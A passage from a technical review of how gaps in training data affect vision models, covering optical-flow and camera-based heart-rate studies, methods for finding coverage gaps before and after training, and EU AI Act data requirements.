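Besides using new data, the researchers reduced the weight of large movements in the training loss. Noise remained a problem for movements of less than a pixel, so they built a second network that kept more fine detail in its first layers and a third to combine the results. Missing data probably caused part of the original problem, but the experiment does not show how much.

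The order of training mattered too. One version of FlowNet had an error of 4.10 on Sintel after training on an equal mixture of FlyingChairs and the 3D scenes, but 3.79 after training on the chairs first and the 3D scenes second.

### What pretrained features and broader data have changed

These early networks learned optical flow from scratch. Newer models often start from a network that has already learned general visual features from very many images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MegaFlow*, built one such model and tested it on Sintel without training it on any Sintel scenes. Its average error on the version of the film without blur was 0.85, compared with 3.77 for one of the FlowNets in the 2016 study, which was trained only on FlyingChairs.

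MegaFlow tests the effect of pretraining by comparing smaller versions of its model trained on the same optical flow data, with and without the pretrained features. With 12 layers, pretraining cut the error on Sintel from 2.13 to 1.11 and on KITTI from 11.70 to 6.76. The features came from training on scenes in which nothing moved, so a model can learn from still scenes much of what it needs to estimate motion.

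Large movements are still much harder than small ones. The next table shows MegaFlow's error by the size of the movement. The second version of the film adds motion blur and atmospheric effects to the same scenes.

| Size of movement | Without blur | With blur and atmospheric effects |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 pixels | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 10 to 40 pixels | 0.91 | 1.94 |
| Over 40 pixels | 4.73 | 11.18 |

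For movements over 40 pixels, the effects more than doubled the error. The movements are the same in both versions, so the rise comes from the harder images, although a model trained on more blurred images might have lower error on them. Of the six models compared, MegaFlow had the lowest error on movements over 40 pixels but, in the version without blur, the highest on movements under 10 pixels.

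In *FAST*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of broader data. They collected 6 million image pairs, of which only about 0.6 million contain moving objects. The rest show motionless scenes from two camera positions, so the pixels still shift between images. Adding these pairs to the ones with moving objects lowered the error on KITTI slightly, from 2.13 to 2.05.

A smaller step in the same study had a much larger effect. A model trained on about 70,000 image pairs of flying objects had an error of 6.24 on KITTI. Training on about 500,000 pairs that also included simulated driving in the style of KITTI cut that error to 2.15, while error on Sintel without blur hardly changed (1.05 and 1.06). Both errors should have fallen if the size of the training set had been the main cause, so the relevant kind of scene and motion was probably more important.

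Even the largest FAST model makes large errors on 12.66% of the pixels of moving objects in KITTI, compared with 3.99% of background pixels. The researchers attribute this mainly to objects that move out of the picture, which leaves nothing to match in the second frame. They add that KITTI's labels are imperfect around the edges of objects. But four older models make large errors on only 5% to 8% of the same pixels, and models of their kind usually receive extra training on the test set's own type of scene. Missing training data may therefore account for some of the difference, and the researchers suggest adding more varied moving scenes.

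Neither 2026 study repeats the doubling and tripling experiment, so it is unclear how sensitive current models are to the speeds in their training data. Overall errors are much smaller than in 2018, and a mismatch in speed would probably add fewer pixels of error.

### Heart rate from video of a face

Endpoint error doesn't show whether a model works better for some people than for others. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG), which estimates heart rate from video of the skin, gives a closer view of this. Each heartbeat sends a pulse of blood through the face. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, so the skin's colour changes very slightly with every beat. A typical method works as follows:

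1. Find the face in each frame and leave out the eyes and mouth.
2. Average the red, green and blue values of the remaining skin.
3. Combine the three averages into a single signal and remove changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat.
4. Find the rate at which the signal repeats.

Some of the light from a face has passed through the skin and varies with the pulse, while the rest is glare reflected off the surface. When the head moves, the glare changes, often by more than the pulse changes the light. Regular movement can also be hard to filter out. Someone who takes two steps a second may shake the picture 120 times a minute, which is also a plausible heart rate.

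Weak light brings the small colour change caused by the pulse closer to the camera's noise level. Darker skin contains more melanin, which absorbs light on its way into and out of the skin but does not reduce the glare. Suppose the pulse changes the light from a patch of pale skin by 1 unit and a turn of the head changes the glare by 2 units. If more melanin halves the pulse signal, the same turn changes the light by four times as much as the pulse does, instead of twice as much. Movement can therefore disrupt pulse measurement more on darker skin, even if the training data covers every skin tone equally.

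In *Advancing remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) to facilitate cardiac monitoring in naturalistic settings*, Woelk, Garfinkel and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,436 webcam videos of 77 people. Movement, darker skin and dim light were each associated with larger errors. Gaps in training data cannot explain these effects, because the method uses a fixed formula and is not trained on videos.

### MMPD

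Models that do learn from videos have usually been trained on a narrow set of examples. UBFC, a widely used dataset, has 42 people who mostly sit still. PURE has 10 people and includes talking and head movements. Nearly everyone in both datasets has Fitzpatrick skin type 2 or 3.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the *MMPD* dataset to cover more conditions. They recorded 660 one-minute phone videos of 33 people with skin types 3 to 6, under dim LED, bright LED, incandescent or natural light. The participants sat still, turned their heads, talked, or walked while filming themselves.

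The researchers tested a neural network trained on UBFC, the same network trained on PURE, and a fixed formula called POS, which needs no training. The table shows the average error of each in beats per minute.

| Condition | Network trained on UBFC | Network trained on PURE | POS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 5.3 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Turning the head | 11.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| Talking | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
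| Walking | 24.9 | 27.2 | 17.1 |
| Dim LED light | 8.3 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Bright LED light | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Incandescent light | 8.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Natural light | 10.4 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| Skin type 3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Skin type 4 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Skin type 5 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Skin type 6 | 14.9 | 15.4 | 11.2 |

Walking caused by far the largest errors. When people walked, the networks' estimates had almost no correlation with their true heart rates. Tang and colleagues attribute these failures to the training data, which mostly showed people with lighter skin keeping still.

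A coverage gap is only part of the explanation. POS has no training data, yet its error also rose sharply when people walked, so walking must be harder in itself. But both networks beat POS when people sat still and did worse than POS when people walked, which is what a coverage gap would cause. This comparison depends on the choice of formula, because four of the other five untrained methods had errors of 25 to 30 beats per minute for walking, no better than the networks.

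On videos with head turns, the network trained on PURE, which includes them, had a lower error than the one trained on UBFC. PURE also includes talking, but on videos with talking, the network trained on it did slightly worse. The two datasets differ in cameras and people as well, so neither result isolates the effect of motion.

Lighting had a smaller effect than walking. Errors were highest in natural light, which was at least as bright as the bright LED light, so dimness can't be the reason. Changes in the light during a recording may have mattered more.

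MMPD fills a gap for darker skin and everyday movement, but it leaves out skin types 1 and 2 and averages only about eight people per skin type. These small samples may explain why the network trained on UBFC did worse on type 4 than on type 5.

### A larger dataset with all six skin types

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Camera-Based Remote Physiology Sensing for Hundreds of Subjects Across Skin Tones*, analysed VitalVideo, a dataset of 893 people covering all six skin types, and tested existing networks on a subset of 100 people. One network trained on PURE had an average error of 3.2 beats per minute for skin type 2 and 14.3 for type 6. Training it instead on MMPD, which includes type 6, did not lower the error for type 6, which was 15.7. Tang and colleagues suggest that the compression of MMPD's phone videos damaged the signal. The subset also included only nine people with type 6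 skin.

They then trained networks on groups of 23 people with similar skin. For skin types 5 and 6, training on similar skin often gave better results than training on all 100 people. For types 3 and 4, a varied training set was more useful. Coverage of skin types therefore seems to matter, although poor signal limits what a model can learn from each recording of darker skin.

Adding people to the training set improved accuracy on three other datasets only up to about 300, 500 and 700 people; the highest figure was for MMPD. However, the researchers used only MMPD's recordings of people sitting still, and they did not report VitalVideo errors by type of movement. Training on more people would not necessarily make up for missing kinds of motion.

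### Everyday phone use

The largest recent test took place outside the laboratory. *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that records eight seconds of video when someone unlocks their phone to measure their heart rate. The researchers deliberately recruited people with the darkest skin, who made up about a third of participants overall. The system scores the reliability of each reading and discards doubtful ones. The table shows the results for 101 people in everyday use.

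| Skin group | Attempts that gave a valid reading | Average error of valid readings |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 58% | 5.0% |
| Medium | 45% | 5.1% |
| Darkest | 25% | 7.8% |

All three errors are below the 10% limit in an American standard for consumer heart-rate monitors. But the system gave people in the lightest group more than twice as many readings per attempt as people in the darkest group. The errors also exclude readings the system discarded. If it had kept the same share of readings from each group, the error for the darkest group would probably have been higher.

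Liao and colleagues say their recruitment made the system less sensitive to skin tone. An earlier analysis they cite found an error of 13.6 beats per minute for the darkest skin type, compared with 5.8 for the darkest group in their study. But the two studies used different networks, cameras and participants, and the researchers did not train a second system with fewer dark-skinned participants for comparison.

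Motion was a problem here too, as the few participants with very high errors often moved their heads and talked. Liao and colleagues note that the skin groups may also have differed in physical activity, phones or lighting, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from skin tone.

Other changes can narrow a gap without new participants. In *DIVERSE R-PPG*, Chari, Kabra and colleagues (2020) improved how a fixed method combines signals from different parts of the face. This reduced the average error from 3.94 to 3.74 beats per minute for light skin and from 6.20 to 5.65 for dark skin. An older technique, which gave more weight to the clearest parts of the face, had reduced the error slightly for light skin but raised it by about 1 beat per minute for dark skin.

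A different sensor can help more. Radar measures chest movement, and *Radar-APLANC* (2025) explains that skin tone and lighting do not affect this measurement. *CardiacMamba* (2026) compares methods on recordings of 91 people, 14 with dark skin. The difference in heart-rate error between light and dark skin was 2.22 beats per minute for a camera-only network and 0.67 for an earlier method that combined camera and radar. The camera's limits therefore probably cause part of the gap, and more footage, whether real or made by changing the skin tone in existing videos, may not remove that part.

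### Thin evidence on motion and groups of people

There is little direct evidence that missing motion in training data makes a model work worse for some groups than for others. The published MMPD results give errors by activity and by skin type, but not for combinations such as walking with type 6 skin. The skin comparison leaves out walking. VitalVideo has enough people for a better comparison of skin types, but its analysis does not vary motion. These studies also do not report separate results for people who find it hard to keep still, such as those with a tremor.

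Researchers could directly test whether missing motion contributes to the gap between groups by training one network on videos of people sitting still and another on the same number of videos in which the same people also walk and talk. If the gap during movement were smaller for the second network, missing motion would be part of the cause.

Recent validation studies often test too narrow a range of participants to detect a fault that mainly affects people with the darkest skin, whether they are moving or not. *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate*, from 2025, tested only white people, who sat almost still and did not speak. In 2026, *Clinical Validation of rPPG-Enabled Contactless Pulse Rate Monitoring Software* tested patients in Hong Kong who all had skin types 3 or 4, and *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart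 rate measurement* included nobody with darker skin. All three papers acknowledge their narrow range of participants.

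## Finding gaps before training

The simplest methods for finding coverage gaps before training need a record of the conditions in each image, such as the time of day. If those records are missing, a team can infer the conditions from captions or from the images themselves, or compare embeddings instead. All these methods find conditions that are rare in the training set. To find out whether a model fails in those conditions, the team needs a trained model and labelled test images.

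### Listing the conditions of use

Developers first list the conditions in which people will use the model. If they draw up this list from their training images, it will leave out whatever the images lack. For the crossing camera, they could instead ask traffic engineers and watch the crossing at different hours. They might list 6 scenes (such as a dry road, a wet road and roadworks), 5 types of object (such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users), 3 levels of motion and 4 levels of light, then count the training images that show each item on the list.

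DataEval can condense the counts for one condition into a diversity score. If the condition has N possible values and a share p_i of the images has value i, the score is

(1 / Σ p_i² − 1) / (N − 1)

The score is 1 when the images are spread evenly over the values and 0 when they all share one value. For a set with 95% day and 5% night images, Σ p_i² is 0.905 and the score is about 0.105. Calculating the score separately for each class would show whether nearly all the cyclists appear by day. A score of 1 is not always the goal. In the earlier scaling-law example, average error was lowest with 12.3% night images, not 50%.

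### Checking pairs of conditions

Counting each condition separately can miss rare combinations. The crossing list has 6 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 360 full combinations, and collecting 50 images of each would take 18,000 images, many of them of very unusual situations. Auditors therefore often check pairs of conditions instead, such as "cyclist, unlit night". There are far fewer of these:

(6×5) + (6×3) + (6×4) + (5×3) + (5×4) + (3×4) = 119

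Each image contains six pairs, so a well-chosen image can fill several gaps at once. Thirty suitable combinations cover all 119 pairs, so 50 images of each combination, or 1,500 in total, would show every pair at least 50 times.

The idea comes from software testing. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) note in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that a limited number of component interactions cause nearly all software failures. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, testers who check only small combinations assume that most failures involve few interacting factors. That assumption may not hold for a vision model. A training set can include wheelchair users at night, wheelchair users in the rain, and rainy nights, but no wheelchair user on a rainy night.

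*M³-Test* (2026) points out, for models that answer questions about images, that what a check of pairs can guarantee also depends on how a team divides up its conditions. If the crossing's developers merged motion and light into one condition with 12 values, such as "fast, unlit", they would have 162 pairs to check instead of 119, but they would also check every combination of scene, motion and light.

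Pair coverage is the number of different pairs in the dataset divided by the number of possible pairs. A training set with 101 of the 119 possible pairs has 85% coverage. Developers first have to remove impossible pairs from the list, or they will search for images that cannot exist.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead. In the version that Cody and colleagues use, the measure is

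missing share = (pairs in the second set but not in the training set) / (pairs in the second set)

If a week of footage from the crossing contains 90 pairs, and 9 of them never appear in the training set, the missing share is 10%. The developers no longer have to decide which pairs are possible, but they need footage from the place of use. A pair with a single training image counts as present, although one image is rarely enough to learn from.

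### A test on rotated digits

Cody and colleagues tested whether missing pairs predict errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits, then tested it on 10,000 digits at each of several rotation angles. They described every image by four conditions: which digit it showed, whether that digit has a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and where the image fell on a map of embeddings divided into 25 squares.

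| Rotation | Share of pairs missing from training | Images with a missing pair | Accuracy on those images | Accuracy on the other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 161 | 81% | 96% |
| 30° | 5% | 375 | 51% | 76% |
| 45° | 10% | 1,683 | 18% | 49% |
| 90° | 9% | 3,152 | 9% | 21% |

At every angle, the network did worse on images with a pair missing from training. But most of its errors, including about three quarters of those at 45 degrees, were on images whose pairs all appeared in training.

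The missing share also hardly changed with the rotation angle, while overall accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues report that coverage tracks accuracy, but they base this on the reverse comparison, the share of pairs in upright images that are missing from rotated images. That share rose from 4% to 28%.

The check missed so many errors because the list of conditions did not include rotation. Only the map of embeddings partly captured rotation, and in early experiments without the map, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. Developers who forgot to list darkness could likewise find every pair present in a dataset with no night images.

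### Searching for the most general gaps

If the crossing's training set has no wheelchair users, a full list of gaps will repeat this fact many times: no wheelchair users at night, none on wet roads, none on wet roads at night. Fixing some conditions and leaving the others open gives 140 such descriptions. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) call each description a pattern and show how to report only the most general ones. They report a pattern if too few images match it but enough match every pattern that leaves one more of its conditions open.

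One of their algorithms, Pattern-Breaker, works from general patterns to specific ones. Suppose a dataset has five images: a dry day, a dry night, a rainy night and two rainy days. None of them shows a wheelchair user. The developers want at least one image for each pattern.

1. The algorithm starts with the pattern that leaves everything open. All five images match it.
2. It fixes one condition at a time and counts the matches: no wheelchair user (5), wheelchair user (0), day (3), night (2), dry (2) and rain (3). "Wheelchair user" goes on the list of gaps. The algorithm ignores all more specific patterns with a wheelchair user, since they cannot match more images than the general one.
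3. It fixes a second condition in the remaining patterns, always in the same order so that it never creates a pattern twice. This gives eight new patterns, and each matches at least one image.
4. It fixes the third condition, which gives four more patterns. Each of these also matches at least one image.

The algorithm found the single gap after counting images for 19 of the 27 patterns. If the developers had asked for at least two images per pattern, the list of gaps would also include dry days, dry nights and rainy nights.

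The list of gaps can still be long. Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand gaps in a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes, when they required 50 listings per pattern. Most of the gaps were combinations of five or six attributes. Only one involved a single attribute, and fewer than 40 involved two, so a team that starts with the gaps with the fewest attributes has a manageable task. In the worst case, no algorithm can list the gaps quickly, because there are too many. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, a set of 20 images can have 184,776 most general gaps.

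Someone who knows the subject still has to remove meaningless gaps and decide how many images are enough. Asudeh and colleagues mention a statistical rule of thumb of about 30 examples per group. They tested this on criminal records, with a simple model that predicted reoffending from sex, age, race and marital status. When the training set had no Hispanic women, accuracy on 20 Hispanic women was below 50%. That accuracy rose as the researchers added up to 80 Hispanic women to the training set, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

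Thirty or forty examples are probably far too few for images, because a vision model learns from pixels rather than from four columns of data. Beery and colleagues estimated that recognising a species at new camera sites would take about 10,000 examples.

Counts also do not show which gaps matter most. *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) trains a model repeatedly on different mixes of recorded conditions, such as season and time of day, then fits a statistical model that predicts which new images would help most. This gives more direct evidence than counting, but it requires many training runs.

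### Inferring where photographs come from

Most photographs from the web come without reliable records of where people took them. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used captions to infer the country. They examined three large collections with English captions (Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions), which developers use to train models that handle images and text. The method has four steps:

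1. Choose 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens, roads and flags, and sample up to a million captioned images for each from every collection.
2. Have a language model pick out any place names in the caption, and look up the closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places.
3. Give the matches to the language model, which uses them and the rest of the caption to choose a country. "Cambridge", for example, could be in Britain or the United States.
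4. Use an image classifier to discard pictures that do not show the thing in question. A caption with the word "house" may belong to a picture of the people inside it.

The researchers tested the country predictions on about 57,000 captions with place names from around the world. The method found the right country for 91% of them, and 97% of the countries it gave were correct. Simply matching words against the database found the right country for 80%, but only 24% of its matches were correct.

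The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images with an identifiable country, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. The number of images from a country had a correlation of 0.82 with its GDP. In Re-LAION, the correlation with population was only 0.26.

Some of the imbalance might reflect where things are, since a landlocked country has no sea beaches, so for eight of the 20 things the researchers compared each country's share of the images with its share of the real objects. In Re-LAION, 47.5% of countries had a share of the house pictures that was less than two thirds of their share of real houses.

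Caption language made a large difference. South America accounted for 26.4% of the images with Spanish captions, so a team that collects only images with English captions misses many existing pictures.

### More images do not ensure more variety

Basu and colleagues also measured how varied each country's images were. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a collection contains. It starts with a table of the similarities between all the images' embeddings, divided by the number of images. The eigenvalues λ of this table add up to 1 and act like the shares of different kinds of image. The score is

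exp(−Σ λ log λ)

A set of identical images scores 1, and a set of 100 images with nothing in common scores 100.

In Re-LAION, the correlation between a country's number of images and its variety score averaged 0.54, ranging from 0.25 for apartments to 0.93 for valleys. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because its pictures mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. Collecting more Norwegian images in the same way would probably add mostly the same kinds of scenes.

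The embeddings came from CLIP, which makes more mistakes on photographs from poorer homes. If CLIP also represents those homes in less detail, the score would underestimate their variety.

### What captions leave out

More than half of the English captions gave no clue to the location (55.1% in Re-LAION, 57.6% in DataComp and 58.0% in Conceptual Captions). In Re-LAION, the share was only 19.8% for flags but 83.0% for kitchens and 84.8% for living rooms. The audit therefore has the least location information for home interiors, the kind of scene where tests on Dollar Street found large performance gaps.

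The images without a location may also come from a different mix of countries. People may be more likely to name a place when they are travelling than when they photograph their own kitchen. The 3.8% for Africa is a share of the images that the method could match to a country, so Africa's share of the whole collection could be higher or lower. A country label also doesn't indicate household income, lighting or motion.

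A model that answers questions about images could supply some of these labels. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to describe details like building materials and road type. The model's answers matched the majority of human annotators on 86% of 240 questions. The study measured the variety of generated images, but a team could label training images the same way.

An accuracy of 86% may be too low for finding rare conditions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a dirt road, and the model is wrong 14% of the time whether or not the image shows one. It would correctly label 86 of the 100 images, but it would also report a dirt road in 1,386 of the other 9,900. Dirt roads would appear to be in 14.7% of the images instead of 1%, which would hide the gap. People would need to check a sample of the labels for each rare condition.

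### Coverage within each class

A condition can be common in the dataset as a whole but rare within one class. Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, measure this for each pair of a class y and a concept k, which can be any visible attribute, part or medical sign:

C(y, k) = (images of class y that show concept k) / (all images of class y)

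Suppose the crossing's training set has 100,000 cars, 5,000 of them at night, and 2,000 cyclists, 10 of them at night. Night examples make up 4.9% of all examples, but C is 5% for cars at night and only 0.5% for cyclists at night. Neither the total for night nor the total for cyclists would show this gap.

Ahammed and colleagues calculated C for several datasets. The table shows three of them.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Pairs with C below 5% |
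|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | 39 other facial attributes | 26.9% |
| CUB | 200 bird species | 312 visual attributes | 67.2% |
| Derm7pt | Diagnoses of skin lesions | 28 clinical signs | 33.9% |

Resampling the images to balance the classes left the ranking of the pairs largely unchanged.

A low value does not always mean a coverage gap. In the bird dataset, 53.9% of the pairs never occur, but many of them may not exist in nature. A species that never has red wings needs no training pictures with red wings. The measure is a share, so its meaning also depends on the number of images. Five per cent of the cars is 5,000 examples, but Derm7pt has 413 training images, so 5% of a rare diagnosis there could be a single image.

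The researchers tested whether low coverage goes with poorer results by measuring how well a simple classifier could recognise each concept from a model's embeddings. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are right. The quarter of pairs with the highest coverage scored higher than the lowest quarter by 0.087 for faces, 0.030 for birds and 0.051 for skin lesions. Part of this difference may come from the measure, because F1 tends to be lower when a concept is rare in the test images.

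The researchers then removed the training evidence for selected species-attribute pairs in the bird dataset, but kept the same species and attributes in other pairs. Their model, designed to share what it learns about an attribute across species, scored 0.679 with all the evidence and 0.682 with none for the selected pairs, so removing the evidence did no measurable harm. Without that evidence, the model scored 0.017 higher than one with ordinary training on the same concepts, a difference that could be due to chance.

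This fits the finding by Alloula and colleagues that, for some slices, training on more examples from the slice does little to improve the model's performance on it. Low values of C can help a team decide where to look first, but they are weak evidence that accuracy will suffer.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A team with no list of conditions can still look for thinly covered areas. It passes every image through an encoder, a trained model that turns images into embeddings, and looks for images whose embeddings have few close neighbours. DataEval offers two versions of this method.

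The first counts how many other images lie within a fixed distance, or radius, of each image. With n images and d numbers in each embedding, the radius is

r = (1/√π) × (2k × Γ(d/2 + 1) / n)^(1/d)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula assumes that the embeddings are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1. A ball of radius r has a volume of 2k/n, so it should contain about 2k images. If an image has fewer than k others within the radius, it counts as uncovered. With 10,000 images, k = 20 and only two numbers per embedding, the radius is 0.036. The team would expect about 40 images within that distance and would flag any image with fewer than 20.

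This fails for longer embeddings. With 512 numbers per embedding, the radius is about 5.5, but two random points in the cube are typically about 9.2 apart. Nearly every image would count as uncovered, even in a perfectly uniform dataset, because most of the ball lies outside the cube.

The second version adapts to the data:

score(x) = distance from image x to its k-th nearest neighbour

If k is 3 and an image's nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, its score is 1.1. The team ranks all the images and flags a chosen percentage with the highest scores. DataEval's documentation describes this version as more robust, since real embeddings are almost never spread evenly. However, it flags the same percentage of every dataset regardless of coverage, so it shows which images are most isolated but not whether the dataset is adequate.

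Both versions depend on the encoder. If an encoder was trained on very few kitchens with open fires, it may place images of quite different ones close together. Each image then has many near neighbours, so a poorly covered kind of kitchen looks well covered. The method is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar images, which are the most important ones to find in an audit.

An isolated image may also be junk, such as a corrupted file, a frame from a covered lens or a picture filed in the wrong dataset. A person should look at the flagged images before the team pays for more like them.

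The method also cannot flag a condition that is absent from the training set, such as night, because it scores only the images in the set. The crossing's developers could find such a gap by recording some unlabelled footage at night and measuring the distance from each frame to its nearest training images. This would work only if the encoder represents day and night differently.

### What EU law requires

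Article 10 of the EU AI Act will soon require some developers to look for gaps in their data. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many that can affect people's safety or fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, the article requires training, validation and test data to be relevant to the system's purpose, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people on whom the system is meant to be used and, where it matters for the system's purpose, reflect the particular place and setting of use.

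Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must identify any gaps or shortcomings that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

Article 10 sets no minimum number of images and prescribes no method. Representative data can still contain too few night images for a model to learn from. Listing conditions with the number of images of each would help a developer show that it had considered such gaps.

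The crossing camera would probably count as high-risk, because the Act lists safety components used in managing road traffic. Article 10 does not apply directly to a pedestrian detector inside a car, because cars come under separate EU approval rules.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products under EU product-safety law, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

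Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This matters for audits of images of people because a team cannot count the images by ethnicity or disability without handling sensitive information about those people.

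## Finding gaps after training

After training a model, a team can measure whether the model does worse in the conditions that looked poorly covered. The team can also search for weak slices that nobody thought to list.

### Evaluation by slice

If the test images come with records of their conditions, developers can calculate recall for single conditions and then for pairs such as "cyclist, unlit night".

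The main obstacle to finding gaps is usually the test set. Many teams collect images once and split them at random into training and test sets, so a condition missing from one is missing from the other. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that statistical analysis may not reveal failures that are underrepresented in the test data. For example, in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, a detector seemed equally good at every light level until the researchers made their own very dark images.

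The developers should therefore collect test images for each condition on the list of conditions of use. Each slice needs enough objects for a reliable result, even if the condition is rare. The proportion of each condition in the test set does not have to match its proportion in use, because the developers can later weight each slice's recall by its prevalence in use.

### How many objects a slice needs

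Suppose the true recall is 90% by day and 85% at night. The number of objects needed in each slice to detect this difference is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect the difference in four out of five repeats. Detecting a gap of 10 points, between 90% and 80%, would require only about 200 objects per slice.

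If 5% of the people in a random test collection appear at night, the developers would have to label 13,600 people to get 680 at night. Deliberately recording at night would be much cheaper. The formula also assumes independent objects, so 680 boxes around the same few people in consecutive video frames would not be enough. Wilson and colleagues had only 100 darker-skinned people in their test set. Using a more cautious calculation, they estimated that confirming a five-point gap in AP would take 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

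Testing many slices creates false alarms. The crossing has 119 possible pairs of conditions. If the model did equally well on all of them, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about six. The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but this raises the number of objects needed per slice from 680 to about 1,660.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the slices from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. It finds the last slice whose p-value is at most 5% × rank / 119, and reports that slice and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported gaps should be false alarms. Alternatively, the developers can use half the test images to pick a few suspicious slices and the other half to test only those.

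### When a model supplies the condition labels

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to label conditions that safety experts might list, such as a pedestrian's age or clothing colour. It then searches for single conditions and pairs of conditions with high error.

Wrong labels make real gaps look smaller. Suppose a detector misses 40% of wheelchair users and 10% of everyone else. Of the people whom the labelling model marks as wheelchair users, 60% really are, and of those it marks as others, 98% really are. The measured miss rates are

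marked as wheelchair users: 0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 10% = 28%

marked as others: 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 10% = 10.6%

The gap appears to be about 17 points instead of 30. If the developers know how accurate the labels are, they can solve these two equations for the true rates. Gannamaneni and colleagues did this after checking 60 images by hand for each label.

They tested the method on a network that should have recognised every face in a set of celebrity photographs as a person. The worst slices all involved hats. For women in hats, the measured error was 38%, the corrected error 61% and the true error 69%. But for beardless people in hats, the correction overshot, giving 69% when the true error was 51%. The correction assumes that the detector's errors do not depend on whether the condition label is right. This assumption can fail because a dark or blurred image can easily confuse both the detector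 and the model that labels the condition.

On the driving dataset BDD100K, the method found a slice with a corrected miss rate of about 22%, compared with about 6% for all the pedestrians tested. The researchers left out small pedestrians, partly because size would have dominated the results. Skin colour, clothing colour and occlusion recurred in the weak slices on BDD100K and a European dataset, Cityscapes. But in a human check, only 55% of the Cityscapes pedestrians whom CLIP labelled as dark-skinned were dark-skinned, which makes the finding about skin colour much less certain.

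### Slice discovery

Slice discovery looks for weak slices without a list of conditions. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential method, *Domino*, which has three steps:

1. Embed the test images with CLIP or a similar model of images and text.
2. Group images that have similar embeddings, true labels and predictions. A group might contain pictures of dark streets in which the model wrongly answered "nobody here".
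3. Describe each group in words. Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. The subtraction removes what all pictures of the class share, so the phrase should describe what is special about the group.

The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping groups. Each group j has a size, a typical region of embeddings z, and typical frequencies of true labels y and predictions ŷ. The software adjusts all the groups to maximise

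Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) × P(z_i | j) × P(y_i | j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

where i runs over the images. With a small γ, the groups contain images that look alike. A larger γ favours groups with the same kind of error, even if the images have less in common.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a known weak slice, and Domino found it in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare slices of photographs, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first 35% of the time and in its top ten 57% of the time.

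The researchers created the weak slices by making a type of image rare, adding a misleading correlation, or adding wrong labels. Domino looks for all three in the same way, so its output does not show whether a slice reflects a coverage gap. Like the distance-based checks before training, Domino depends on the quality of the embeddings.

### Checking the descriptions

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether slice discovery helps people reach correct conclusions. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 images chosen by Domino, by a similar method called PlaneSpot, or at random from the model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on.

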